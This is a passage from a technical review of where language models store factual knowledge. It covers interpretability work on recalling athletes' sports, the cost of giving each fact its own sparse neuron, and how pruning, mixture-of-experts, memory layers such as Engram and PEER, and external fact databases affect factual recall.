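The team then considered a two-stage explanation, which starts from a limit on what one neuron can do. A neuron that adds up evidence from first names and surnames can't recognise an arbitrary list of people. Suppose it activates when the total exceeds 4, and Michael adds 3, Jordan 2, Tim 1 and Duncan 4. It responds to the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both score 5, but it also responds to "Michael Duncan", which scores 7. No choice of numbers can avoid this, because the scores of the two wrong combinations always add up to the same amount as the scores of the two right ones. If both right ones exceed the threshold, at least one of the wrong ones must as well.

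Early layers could solve this by giving each full name a code almost unrelated to the codes of similar names. Later layers could then use the code to look up the sport. A strict version of this explanation failed because the sport was already partly readable in the early layers and became gradually clearer. A looser version, in which the early layers scramble names but also store some facts, fitted most of the evidence but was very hard to disprove.

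The team did find one neuron that separated baseball players from other athletes fairly well. Removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.17 to 0.28. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links". Even a neuron that perfectly identified baseball players would not explain how the model recognises each one.

Nanda and colleagues stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work and concluded that there might be little structure to find. A rule has intermediate steps that a researcher can look for, but knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict that George Brett played baseball. A model could store these facts readably, with one neuron per athlete, but nothing in training favors that over a more compact solution. The researchers recommend treating the early layers as a lookup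 table and studying how later layers use its output.

The study is good evidence against the simplest explanations, but it covers only one kind of fact in one model. With 1,500 facts and about 50,000 neurons in the layers studied, many explanations could fit the data equally well. The model was also dense, and sparse training could make a readable lookup table the better solution, provided that the table doesn't need too many neurons.

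### The price of one neuron per fact

As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream has 4,096 channels and a fact carries 20 bits, enough to choose one of about a million answers. A dense neuron has 4,096 read weights and 4,096 write weights. At 2 bits each, these 8,192 weights could hold 16,384 bits, or about 800 facts. Storing only one fact in the neuron would therefore use about 1/800 of its capacity.

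If the neuron reads from only 8 channels and writes to only 8, it has 16 nonzero weights, which could hold 32 bits at the same rate. That is only 1.6 times the capacity needed to store a single 20-bit fact.

A computer also has to record where the nonzero weights are, and each position among 4,096 channels takes 12 bits. With 2 bits for its value, each weight takes 14 bits and the neuron takes 224, about 11 times the size of the fact. The gap would be smaller in practice, because a dense model also stores its weights with more precision than it uses. If both models use 8-bit weights, ten dense weights take 80 bits and the sparse neuron takes 320, or 4 times as many.

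| Cost of one 20-bit fact | Superposed in a dense layer | One dense neuron | One sparse neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 1/800 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights, including zeros | 10 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Nonzero weights | 10 | 8,192 | 16 |
| Storage with 8-bit weights | 80 bits | 65,536 bits | 320 bits |
| Multiplications per token, skipping zeros | 10 | 8,192 | 16 |

Making facts readable by giving each one its own sparse neuron therefore takes about 800 times as many neurons and total weights as superposition, 4 times as much storage and 1.6 times as many nonzero weights. It also needs 1.6 times as much computation if the hardware can skip every zero, but about 800 times as much if it can't.

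A dense model with 7 billion weights might hold 14 billion bits, which corresponds to 700 million facts. Storing each fact in its own sparse neuron would take 11.2 billion nonzero weights, which is not an extreme number. But it would also take 700 million neurons, about 150 times as many as GPT-3 has, and matrices with 5.7 trillion entries. The model would have to evaluate all 700 million neurons on every token unless something selected the relevant ones in advance.

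The most important assumption is that a few channels are enough to identify the subject. There are about 2⁸¹ ways to choose 8 of 4,096 channels, which is plenty, but other text may activate the same channels. If a quarter of the channels are active at any time, as in Gao and colleagues' models, a given set of eight will all be active by chance on about 1 token in 65,000. With 700 million neurons, there would be more than 10,000 false matches per token. If only 5% of channels are active, there would be about one false match every 40 tokens.

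These estimates treat the channels as independent, but similar subjects will share some of them, as two people called Michael would. A neuron can distinguish similar subjects better by also using the strength and sign of each channel. But if it needed 100 input channels instead of 8, it would have 108 nonzero weights, and the waste per nonzero weight would rise from 1.6 to about 11. The example also leaves out the earlier layers that would have to write a distinctive code for each subject. Google DeepMind's team could not fully explain how Pythia does this even for two-word names.

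Other assumptions affect the result less. A birth city from Allen-Zhu and Li's list carries only 7.6 bits, so a sparse neuron that stored just that would hold about a quarter as many bits per nonzero weight as a dense layer. But one neuron could store several facts about the same person. With 8 inputs and 40 outputs, it could store five 20-bit facts in 48 nonzero weights, slightly fewer than the 50 a dense layer would need. It would still respond to only one person, although later layers would have to select the fact needed to answer the prompt.

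The figure of 2 bits per weight comes from dense models and may not apply to sparse ones, where the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. In principle, the choice of eight output channels could specify a 20-bit answer by itself. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether training would find such an arrangement, especially for facts that appear only a few times in the training text.

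## What sparsity does to measured factual recall

Most measurements of factual recall in sparse networks come from models that weren't designed to be interpretable. Researchers have removed weights from trained dense models and added or removed experts in mixture-of-experts models. Both kinds of experiment help predict how sparsity would affect world knowledge in an interpretable model.

### Removing weights from a trained model

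In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four dense models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. Their main method, SparseGPT, runs a small sample of text through each layer, then deletes weights and adjusts the rest to change the layer's output as little as possible. The model gets no further training.

The researchers compared closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory, with tasks whose prompts contain everything the model needs. Some prompts include a passage with the answer. Others include a passage with a made-up answer that contradicts the real one, so remembering the fact doesn't help. The rest give the model 32 labelled examples, and it has to work out the rule behind the labels. The table shows how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

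| Task | Test | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Recall a fact | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Find the answer in a passage | TriviaQA, with evidence | 50% |
| Find the answer in a passage | Natural Questions | 60% |
| Use a made-up answer from a passage | DisentQA | 70% |
| Learn a rule from examples | Three types of rule | 60–70% |

The comparison between questions with and without a passage is the most convincing, because the model has to write out the answer in both cases. The 5% limit is more lenient for rules with two labels, where guessing is right half the time. A 5% relative drop from 80% accuracy to 76% removes about 13% of the model's advantage over guessing.

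Smaller dense models showed the same pattern. Replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one from the same family lowered performance on closed-book questions by more than 5%, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model was good enough when the prompt contained the evidence. These smaller models had not been pruned, so the loss of facts seems to depend on the number of weights as well as on damage from pruning.

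Jin and colleagues also pruned the MLP and attention layers of one model separately. Removing 60% of the MLP weights lowered closed-book accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, although both had similar effects on the model's ability to learn rules. This fits the view that MLPs hold most of the facts. However, the MLPs in that model have about twice as many weights as the attention layers, so pruning 60% of the MLP weights also removed about twice as many weights.

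### Tests on newer models

The models in that study are now several generations old. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) applied SparseGPT to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The paper reports that the model's performance on closed-book questions from the MuSiQue test collapsed when between 30% and 40% of its weights were removed. Its performance on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, held up until more weights were removed.

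MuSiQue is a harsh test of recall because each question combines two to four facts. If a pruned model still recalls 80% of the facts, it will recall all three facts in a three-part question only about half the time. The result agrees with the earlier study about the sparsity at which recall starts to fall, but it probably overstates how many single facts the model has lost.

Pruning easily damages long reasoning too. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) found that standard pruning makes reasoning models much less accurate and often makes their reasoning longer. The usual methods choose which weights to keep by running a sample of text through the model, and that sample contains only prompts. Adding the model's own reasoning to the sample substantially reduced the damage. Pruning therefore tends to preserve the abilities the model uses to process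 the sample. A small sample can cover common reasoning steps but not most of the facts stored in a model, which may be one reason recall suffers early.

General claims that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning need some care. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

pruned score = original score × P₀(1 − r)^α

where r is the share of the model removed, α sets how quickly the score falls, and P₀ corrects for a poor fit near r = 0. They found α = 0.22 for reasoning and 2.42 for question answering. With half the model removed, the formula predicts that reasoning keeps 82% of its score and question answering only 27%.

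The reasoning tests are all multiple-choice, though, and guessing would score about 35% on average. By the formula, 90% pruning lowers a model's score from 67% to 38%, which is hardly better than guessing. A small α can therefore describe a model that has lost nearly all its ability. The only question-answering test, CoQA, supplies a passage containing the answer, so the steep decline in its scores isn't evidence about recall. If anything, the decline conflicts with Jin and colleagues' finding that models can still use a passage after moderate pruning. The newer study includes methods that remove whole layers or channels, which may explain the difference.

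### Why facts are hard to compress

Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while a small set of reusable parameters can handle many kinds of learning from a prompt. A simpler experiment in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) supports the idea. It trained GPT-2 models on number sequences that were either random or generated by short programs. Rounding the weights more and more coarsely made the models forget the random sequences, which have no shorter description, far sooner than the patterned ones.

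The matrix memory described earlier, with 10,000 facts stored in a million weights, shows what deletion does to superposed facts. Suppose someone keeps a random share p of the weights. The score of the correct answer falls from 1 to about p. Interference falls more slowly, from about 0.1 to 0.1√p, because it is a sum of many random contributions. The ratio of the correct score to the interference is then

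p / (0.1√p) = 10√p

The highest of the 10,000 wrong scores is about four times the typical interference. With 40% of the weights removed, the correct score is 7.7 times the typical interference, and the lookup still works. With 80% removed, it is 4.5 times, and many lookups fail. Removing weights shrinks every fact's margin rather than erasing particular facts, and the facts with the smallest margins fail first. A fuller memory starts with smaller margins, so it tolerates less pruning. SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove much more carefully than this, but real models also pass a fact through many layers.

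### Reciting text and knowing facts

Forgetting the exact wording of a text is different from forgetting facts. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed attention heads from three dense models. They kept each model's weights fixed, attached an on-off switch to each head, and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

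In GPT-2-XL, this pruning removed 729 of 1,200 attention heads. Perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 10.08 to 9.16. Before pruning, the model could recite 5,540 training passages, reproducing the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. Afterwards it could recite only 473, a drop of 91.5%. Removing the same number of heads at random also stopped most recitation but raised perplexity to 147, so keeping perplexity low depends on which heads are removed.

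Exact recitation is a very strict test, since one different token counts as a failure, so this result doesn't show that the model lost most of its memory and little else. If each of the 32 tokens had an independent 92.6% chance of being right, the model would recite only 8.5% of the passages, the share that survived here. A model could fail on every passage by changing one word in each and still know all the facts in them. Models can also recite text without being able to answer questions about it, as some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models did with biographies.

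Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call verbatim reproduction a narrow proxy for memorisation. Their other measures, perplexity and the accuracy of predicting a passage's last word, don't measure factual recall on its own either. They also left the MLPs unchanged, which may hold much of the factual knowledge. The study is good evidence that a model can lose exact wording and still predict text well, but we can't tell from it whether the model could still name the capital of a country.

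### Adding experts that most tokens don't use

MoEs give a much more favourable result. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their invented-biography test after replacing each MLP in GPT-2 with 32 experts. If the residual stream has d channels, each expert has 2d² weights and each attention layer has 4d². A layer therefore has 4d² + 64d² = 68d² weights in total, but it uses only 6d² of them (8.8%) on a token when the router picks one expert.

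Counting all its experts, the MoE's capacity per weight was only 1.3 times lower than the dense model's after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5 times lower after 100. If the dense model stores 2 bits per weight, the MoE stores about 1.5 bits. That comes to about 17 bits for each weight that a single token uses, which is more than a 16-bit number can hold. Most of the facts must be stored in experts that the token doesn't use.

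In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) found a similar result when they trained models to memorise phone books of invented names and eight-digit numbers. They recorded the largest book each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. Its size depended on the model's total number of parameters, regardless of how many each token used. An MoE that used 42 million parameters per token did better than a dense model that used ten times as many.

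They also explain why routing works so well for this task. Suppose a model must memorise arbitrary yes-or-no labels for a million random 100-dimensional inputs. A dense model needs on the order of a million parameters, by the same kind of counting argument as before. An MoE with 100 experts can send about 10,000 inputs to each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each input uses about 10,000 parameters in its expert and 10,000 in the router. The model still has about a million parameters in total, so routing reduces computation but not storage.

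Adding experts helped little when the same researchers trained models to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point graph, but making the models wider did help. They prove a related result for one-layer models, in which attention has to compress the whole graph into a vector as wide as the residual stream before any expert runs. If the vector is too narrow to hold the necessary information, the experts cannot recover it, however many there are.

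The division also appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. MoEs roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on five tests of world knowledge, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. The text included Wikipedia and the training questions for the benchmarks, so these tests mostly measured recall of material the models had seen.

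Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, varied the number of experts from 8 to 256 and trained every model on 125 billion tokens. With compute per token held constant, adding experts kept improving accuracy on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding experts helped only up to a point and then lowered accuracy, even though pretraining loss was still falling. Neither further training by reinforcement learning nor letting the models use more compute to answer removed this difference.

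The decline in reasoning may come partly from too little data. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Adding experts beyond that leaves fewer tokens per parameter. Scores on knowledge tests kept improving past this point.

The two studies separate knowledge from reasoning differently. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short description, as memorisation, while Jelassi and colleagues classify it as common sense. The findings about trivia questions and phone books don't depend on that choice.

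### Deleting experts

Removing experts after training reverses some of these gains. Yang, Tian and Song (2025), in *MoE Pathfinder*, deleted half the experts in Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight per layer and uses two on each token. To choose which to keep, they looked for sequences of experts that carried strong signals through the model and reproduced each layer's output well. The last column below gives the share of the model's original advantage over guessing that remained after the deletion.

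| Test | Before | After | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.9% | 54.3% | 68% |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 62.4% | 49.3% | 65% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 58.5% | 38.7% | 66% |
| HellaSwag, plausible endings | 64.8% | 56.5% | 79% |
| WinoGrande, resolving pronouns | 76.1% | 74.2% | 93% |

Yang, Tian and Song say that knowledge-intensive tasks are more sensitive to deleting experts, and suggest that these tasks draw on a broad set of them. Performance on pronouns held up well, but performance on mathematics fell as much as on the exams, so the results don't separate knowledge from reasoning.

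These results may also understate how much knowledge a single pruned model would lose. The researchers used questions from each test's own training set to choose which experts to keep, so the medical scores come from a model pruned using medical questions. With only a quarter of the experts deleted, this model kept 96% of its advantage on MedQA, but it may have lost a great deal of knowledge about law or geography.

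These losses are consistent with the gains from adding experts. An expert that is inactive on one token still stores information that other tokens need. If a dense model has 100 million weights and stores 200 million bits, an MoE that uses the same number of weights per token could have 1.13 billion in total and store about 1.7 billion bits, according to Allen-Zhu and Li's results. Deleting the weights that are inactive on any one token would destroy most of the information the MoE stores. Pruning a dense model does the same kind of damage because the removed weights also stored information.

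Weight-sparse training removes connections while training continues, so a model can relearn what it lost. Pruned models had no chance to reorganise around their missing weights, so their failures don't carry over to weight-sparse models. The success of MoEs at storing facts doesn't carry over either, because an idle expert's weights can still store information used for other tokens, while a weight-sparse model's zeros apply to every token and can store information only through their positions.

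### The missing measurement

The models built for readability were trained on data containing little world knowledge. Gao and colleagues used Python code, Korznikov and colleagues used simple stories, as did Drori, and Sheng and Fu used logical proofs. None of them measured how many facts a model trained with sparse weights from the start can store.

The closest evidence is that Takahashi and colleagues' TopK models scored low on science. But those models limit activations rather than weights, and they may have lost general ability rather than facts.

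Comparing models at equal pretraining loss, as Gao and colleagues did, would not settle how weight sparsity affects factual recall. Jelassi and colleagues found that MoEs did better than dense models on world knowledge even when both predicted ordinary text equally well. Two models can reach the same loss by learning different things, so a weight-sparse model might match a dense one by learning grammar well but few facts.

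Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies would allow a direct test. Researchers would train weight-sparse models on them and vary L0 separately from the total number of weights. For each combination, they would add people until the number of stored bits stopped rising. For models with one million nonzero weights, the possible results look like this:

| Total weights | Bits stored at 2 per nonzero weight | Most that the positions could add |
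|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 million | 0 |
| 16 million | 2 million | 5.4 million |
| 256 million | 2 million | 9.4 million |

Two million bits is enough for about 33,000 people. If capacity stayed at two million bits in every row of the table, extra width would make the model more readable without helping it store more. If capacity rose with width, training would be storing facts in the choice of connections, and very wide sparse models would look much more promising. Capacity could also fall below two million bits if training can't find good connections. That seems most likely for rare facts, so the experiment should use both 100 and 1,000 exposures. It should also introduce some people before the connections become sparse and others afterwards, to test whether the model still recalls the earlier facts.

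The experiment would have to drop Gao and colleagues' bigram table or count it towards the total. The biographies use 3,275 different tokens, so the table would have 10.7 million entries, over ten times the number of nonzero weights in the example. A TopK version would also have to relax Korznikov and colleagues' rule for resetting rarely active neurons. In a dataset with more than about 20,000 people, the rule would reset a neuron that was active for only one person, on a tenth of the tokens in their biography.

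To test whether the facts are readable as well as stored, the researchers could also remove each neuron in turn and count how many people the model loses facts about. Removing a neuron that stores facts about one person should affect only those facts, while removing a superposed neuron would slightly weaken the facts about many people. Because the researchers invented everyone in the dataset, they could check every fact, which is impossible with ordinary text.

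Such a test could start small. Allen-Zhu and Li needed 8.5 days on 64 A100 graphics processors to train a dense model on facts about ten million people, with 1,000 exposures each. A model with one million nonzero weights would need facts about only a few tens of thousands of people, although its zero weights would add computation that the dense experiment didn't need.

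## Keeping facts in a separate lookup memory

Storing each fact in its own neuron is practical only if the model can select the relevant neurons in advance. A memory layer makes that selection with little computation. It replaces an MLP with a large table of trainable entries and reads only a few of them for each token. Researchers hope the table can hold the facts while a fairly small network around it handles grammar and reasoning.

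### Searching a million entries with two short lists

Each entry has a key, which serves as its address, and a value, the vector it contributes to the residual stream. The layer computes a query vector from the stream and looks for the keys that have the largest dot products with the query. With a million entries and keys of 512 numbers, comparing the query with every key would take over 500 million multiplications per token.

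Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, avoided this by building each key from two halves. The layer has two lists of 1,024 half-keys, and every pairing of one half-key from each list is the key of one entry. That gives 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, entries. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes the arrangement as a grid, in which one list supplies the rows and the other the columns.

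The layer also splits the query into halves, q₁ and q₂. If cᵢ and c′ⱼ are half-keys from the two lists, the score of entry (i, j) is

score(i, j) = q₁·cᵢ + q₂·c′ⱼ

The layer therefore makes only 2,048 comparisons with half-keys per token, which takes about half a million multiplications. It keeps the k highest-scoring half-keys from each list, adds the two scores in each of their k² pairings, and selects the k entries with the highest totals. Suppose k is 2, the best scores in the first list are 5 and 4, and the best in the second are 3 and 2.5. The four pairings score 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5, so the layer reads the entries for the first two.

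This shortcut always finds the same entries as a full search. If a half-key is not among the best k in its list, at least k others score higher with the same partner, so none of its pairings can be among the best k overall.

A softmax turns the selected scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the selected values. In their main experiments, Lample and colleagues used a memory with 262,144 entries, and four separate queries each selected 32 of them. A 12-layer model with one memory reached a perplexity of 15.6 on news articles, compared with 16.0 for a 24-layer model without one, and ran twice as fast.

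For the 700 million facts in the earlier example, stored one per entry, the two lists would need only about 26,500 half-keys each. Product keys thus solve most of the computing problem, but the table still takes a lot of storage. If each value has 4,096 numbers, the table contains 2.9 trillion weights, about half as many as 700 million ordinary neurons would need.

### Entries that compute something

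An entry in this kind of memory always contributes the same vector, scaled up or down. In *Mixture of A Million Experts*, He (2024) replaced each value with a neuron. His design, called PEER, looks up entries in the same way, but entry i outputs

eᵢ(x) = σ(uᵢ·x)vᵢ

where uᵢ is a read vector and vᵢ a write vector. Each entry is thus an expert with a single neuron. Eight queries select 16 experts each, so a token uses 128 neurons out of about a million. Unlike a TopK gate, PEER computes only the activations it has selected. Its experts share half-keys but not weights, whereas Monet's experts share halves of their weights.

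With equal training compute, the best PEER model had a perplexity of 16.45 on web text, compared with 17.12 for a mixture of 128 large experts, 17.36 for the best product-key memory, and 18.31 for a dense model. PEER selected nearly all of its million experts at least once on the test text.

### More facts for the same computation

In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta built lookup tables with up to 64 million entries and 128 billion parameters. Their improved design replaces three MLPs with memory layers that share one lookup table, and adds a gate that depends on the input. The results table lists models that use roughly as much computation as a 1.3-billion-parameter dense model, followed by Llama 2, a larger dense model. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense with two options per question, so guessing scores 50.

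| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| MoE | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 | 73.3 |
| Memory, 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory, 64 million entries | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, dense | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

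Adding the largest memory nearly doubled the dense model's score on TriviaQA. The resulting model almost matched Llama 2 7B, which used ten times as much training compute.

The advantage over the MoE is less convincing. The MoE had nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model but did no better on TriviaQA, which conflicts with Jelassi and colleagues' finding that experts are good at storing facts. During training, each expert selected the tokens it processed, but during testing the router assigned each token to one expert. This mismatch may have put the MoE at a disadvantage.

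The table also uses its parameters much less efficiently than a dense network. The largest memory model has about 20 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B and still recalls slightly less. This may be partly because it was trained on 1 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, so rare facts came up less often in its training. Still, a memory layer, like an MoE, mainly saves computation rather than storage.

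Berges and colleagues also added 64 billion memory parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model. After training on a trillion tokens, it scored 68.2 on TriviaQA and 63.0 on MMLU, compared with 63.6 and 59.7 for the same model without the memory. Its score was about two points higher on one of two programming tests and two points lower on the other.

A table can replace only part of the network. The memory layers share their entries, so adding another takes no extra storage, but it removes an MLP. Three memory layers lowered the loss from 2.11 to 2.06, but six brought it back to 2.11, so the MLPs evidently do something that the table can't.

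### Engram and the choice between experts and memory

In a product-key memory, the address depends on the residual stream, so predicting which entries a token will read requires running the model. DeepSeek's Engram computes the address from the text itself. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram as a modern version of the n-gram table, which stores an entry for every short sequence of words. Engram resembles the bigram table in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, but its entries are vectors that later layers can process.

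At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. It turns each sequence into a row number using a hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles its input into a number. It uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, and joins the rows it finds into one vector. At the end of "Princess of Wales", for example, it retrieves rows for "of Wales" and for the whole phrase.

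The retrieved vector is the same in every context, so the model needs a way to ignore it. From the retrieved vector, Engram computes a key k and a value v, and adds αv to the stream, where

α = sigmoid(h·k / √d)

Here h is the residual stream, d is its width, and the layer first rescales both h and k. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, α can fall towards zero. (A small additional step mixes the results from neighbouring positions.)

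Because the addresses are known in advance, the table doesn't have to be stored in a graphics processor's scarce memory. Cheng and colleagues kept a table with 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, which slowed the model by less than 3%.

They then tested different ways to divide a fixed number of parameters between the experts and the table. Their MoE had 9.9 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion were active on each token and the rest were idle. With all the idle parameters in experts, the loss was 1.7248. Moving about 20% of them into the table lowered the loss to 1.7109, and the best share for the table was between 20% and 25% at both sizes tested. Even with about 60% in the table, the loss was no worse than with experts alone, but beyond that the model had too few experts.

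The researchers applied this result to larger models, all trained on 262 billion tokens with 3.8 billion parameters active per token. The smaller Engram model has 55 experts for the router to choose from instead of 72, and puts the freed parameters into a 5.7-billion-parameter lookup table. The larger model's table has 18.5 billion parameters.

| Test | Dense, 4 billion | MoE, 27 billion | Engram, 27 billion | Engram, 40 billion |
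|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA, questions about named subjects | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

With the same total number of parameters, Engram improved reasoning more than recall. It gained 5 points on BBH but only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. This makes sense if experts were already storing facts well. To explain the reasoning gains, the researchers say that an ordinary model uses its first few layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, whereas the table supplies this at once and leaves more layers for other work. In support of this, activity in layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to activity in about layer 12 of the MoE.

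Cheng and colleagues switched off the lookup table in a trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original values, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. Without the table, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, or about 15 points, which is less than half the score of the dense model that never had a table. If the table supplies the model's representation of a name, removing it would also block access to facts about that person stored in the experts. Reading comprehension held up, so the damage wasn't general, but the test measures how much recall depends on the table rather than how many of the facts are stored there.

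Several projects have since extended the idea. *FactorEngram* (2026) built the entries from shared components and tested them in models of 340 million and 1 billion parameters. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) reused a trained table, unchanged, in a second model. The table helped when the second model looked up sequences of tokens, but it helped little when the model looked up single tokens.

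*NGM* (2026) adds a phrase lookup with no trained table to six existing models of up to 8 billion parameters, and reports better average scores on ten tests for all six. This lookup has no trained entries in which to store new facts, so part of the benefit of lookup modules probably comes from presenting phrases to the model in a more convenient form.

### Few entries read, many meanings per entry

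A memory layer makes it easy to list the entries that a token used, which might be only 128 out of a million. It's much harder to know what each entry means, because thousands of unrelated tokens may also use it.

Storing only one fact per entry would waste nearly all of the entry's capacity, as it would with a dense neuron. At 2 bits per parameter, a value with 1,024 numbers can hold about 100 facts of 20 bits each.

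In Engram, hashing forces phrases to share rows. After Engram merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", its vocabulary has about 99,000 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁵ three-token sequences. If a table has a million rows and the training text contains 100 million different phrases, each row serves about 100 unrelated phrases. Two phrases will almost never share all eight of their rows, so the combination identifies the phrase even though no single row does. This is much like superposition, except that the overlaps come from a fixed rule instead of training. A table without collisions would be easier to read, but *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that phrase-level memory of that kind needs more precise entries.

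Engram's gates are easier to interpret than its rows. In examples from Cheng and colleagues, a gate opens at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". However, each token has eight gates, and the researchers displayed the ones that best matched such phrases, noting that not all gates had an interpretable pattern. An open gate also shows only that the model used what it retrieved, not what that was.

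PEER's entries are experts with one neuron each, so they are simple enough to study individually. *Interpretable by Construction*, which builds on PEER, found that groups of experts specialised in code, biomedical text or academic citations without any labels, but this doesn't show what each expert computes.

An answer may depend on several memory entries together, even when researchers know exactly which words each entry came from. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory that the model fills while it reads a text, so researchers can trace each entry to particular words. In one test, the model had to find a six-digit number in a long passage. At each step it read 16 entries, most but not all of which contained the right next token, and it succeeded by combining them.

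### Teaching a model through a few hundred entries

The best evidence about how memory layers store facts comes from attempts to add new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 TriviaQA facts, one at a time, to a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory entries. They trained it on a batch of paraphrases of each fact.

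Training every entry that the paraphrases used made the model forget other things, because some of those entries also help with grammar or general topics. The researchers therefore ranked entries by

(reads of the entry / all reads in the batch) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that use the entry. With 1,000 background batches, an entry that appears in all of them scores zero, however often the new fact uses it. An entry that accounts for 0.1% of the reads and appears in only nine background batches scores 0.0046. They updated the 500 highest-ranked entries and left the rest of the model unchanged.

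Afterwards, the memory model's score on Natural Questions, which tests other facts, fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when the researchers trained all the weights of an ordinary model and by 71% when they trained a small adapter. The memory model used a different optimisation method, but it also forgot less when all the models used the same one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

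Lin and colleagues then looked for the entries that belong to a fact. They took the entries that the model read on every paraphrase of the fact and again when answering the question, counted over all the tokens, and typically found 100 to 500. For a question about the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp*, the set had 169 entries, and updating 25 of them was enough for the model to answer correctly. For a question about the first American-born winner of golf's British Open, the set had 193 entries, and the model needed 100 of them updated.

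So a fact occupies dozens of entries. The experiment doesn't show how many facts each entry holds, but sharing entries seems unavoidable in a large collection of facts. If a million entries stored 10 million facts, with 25 entries per fact, each entry would help store 250 facts on average.

The results are still useful for control. Someone can change a fact by adjusting 500 of the table's million entries and record exactly which ones changed. Lin and colleagues did not attempt the separate task of reading the table to find out what the model already knows.

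### Facts as text in a database

A more drastic solution is to store the facts as text outside the network. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look up names, dates and places in a database instead of memorising them.

They first had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents and used the results to train a smaller model, which marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million entries of the form

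(entity, relation) → value

such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15th, 1769. In the training text, a lookup precedes each marked fact. The model learns to write the entity and the relation, but the loss skips the value, so training does not reward memorising it. When the finished model writes a lookup, the program finds the most similar entry in the database and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

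At 20 bits per value, the database would hold about 1.1 billion bits. A dense model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need about 550 million parameters to hold that much, more than Zhao and colleagues' largest model has. The table below shows results for their largest model. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and T-REx tests whether the model can complete short factual statements.

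| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Trained with the database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same model, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 |

With its database, the small model nearly matched Llama 2, which has 18 times as many parameters. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, because their models trained only on Wikipedia. The small model can be fairly compared with the ordinary model, since both learned from the same text.

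In this design, anyone can read, correct or delete the facts in the database, such as those about Napoleon. When the model makes a mistake, a researcher can check whether it wrote the wrong lookup, the search returned the wrong entry, or the entry was wrong. In a test with 200 invented authors, deleting the entries for 5% of them made the model behave as if it had never learned about those authors, without harming its other knowledge.

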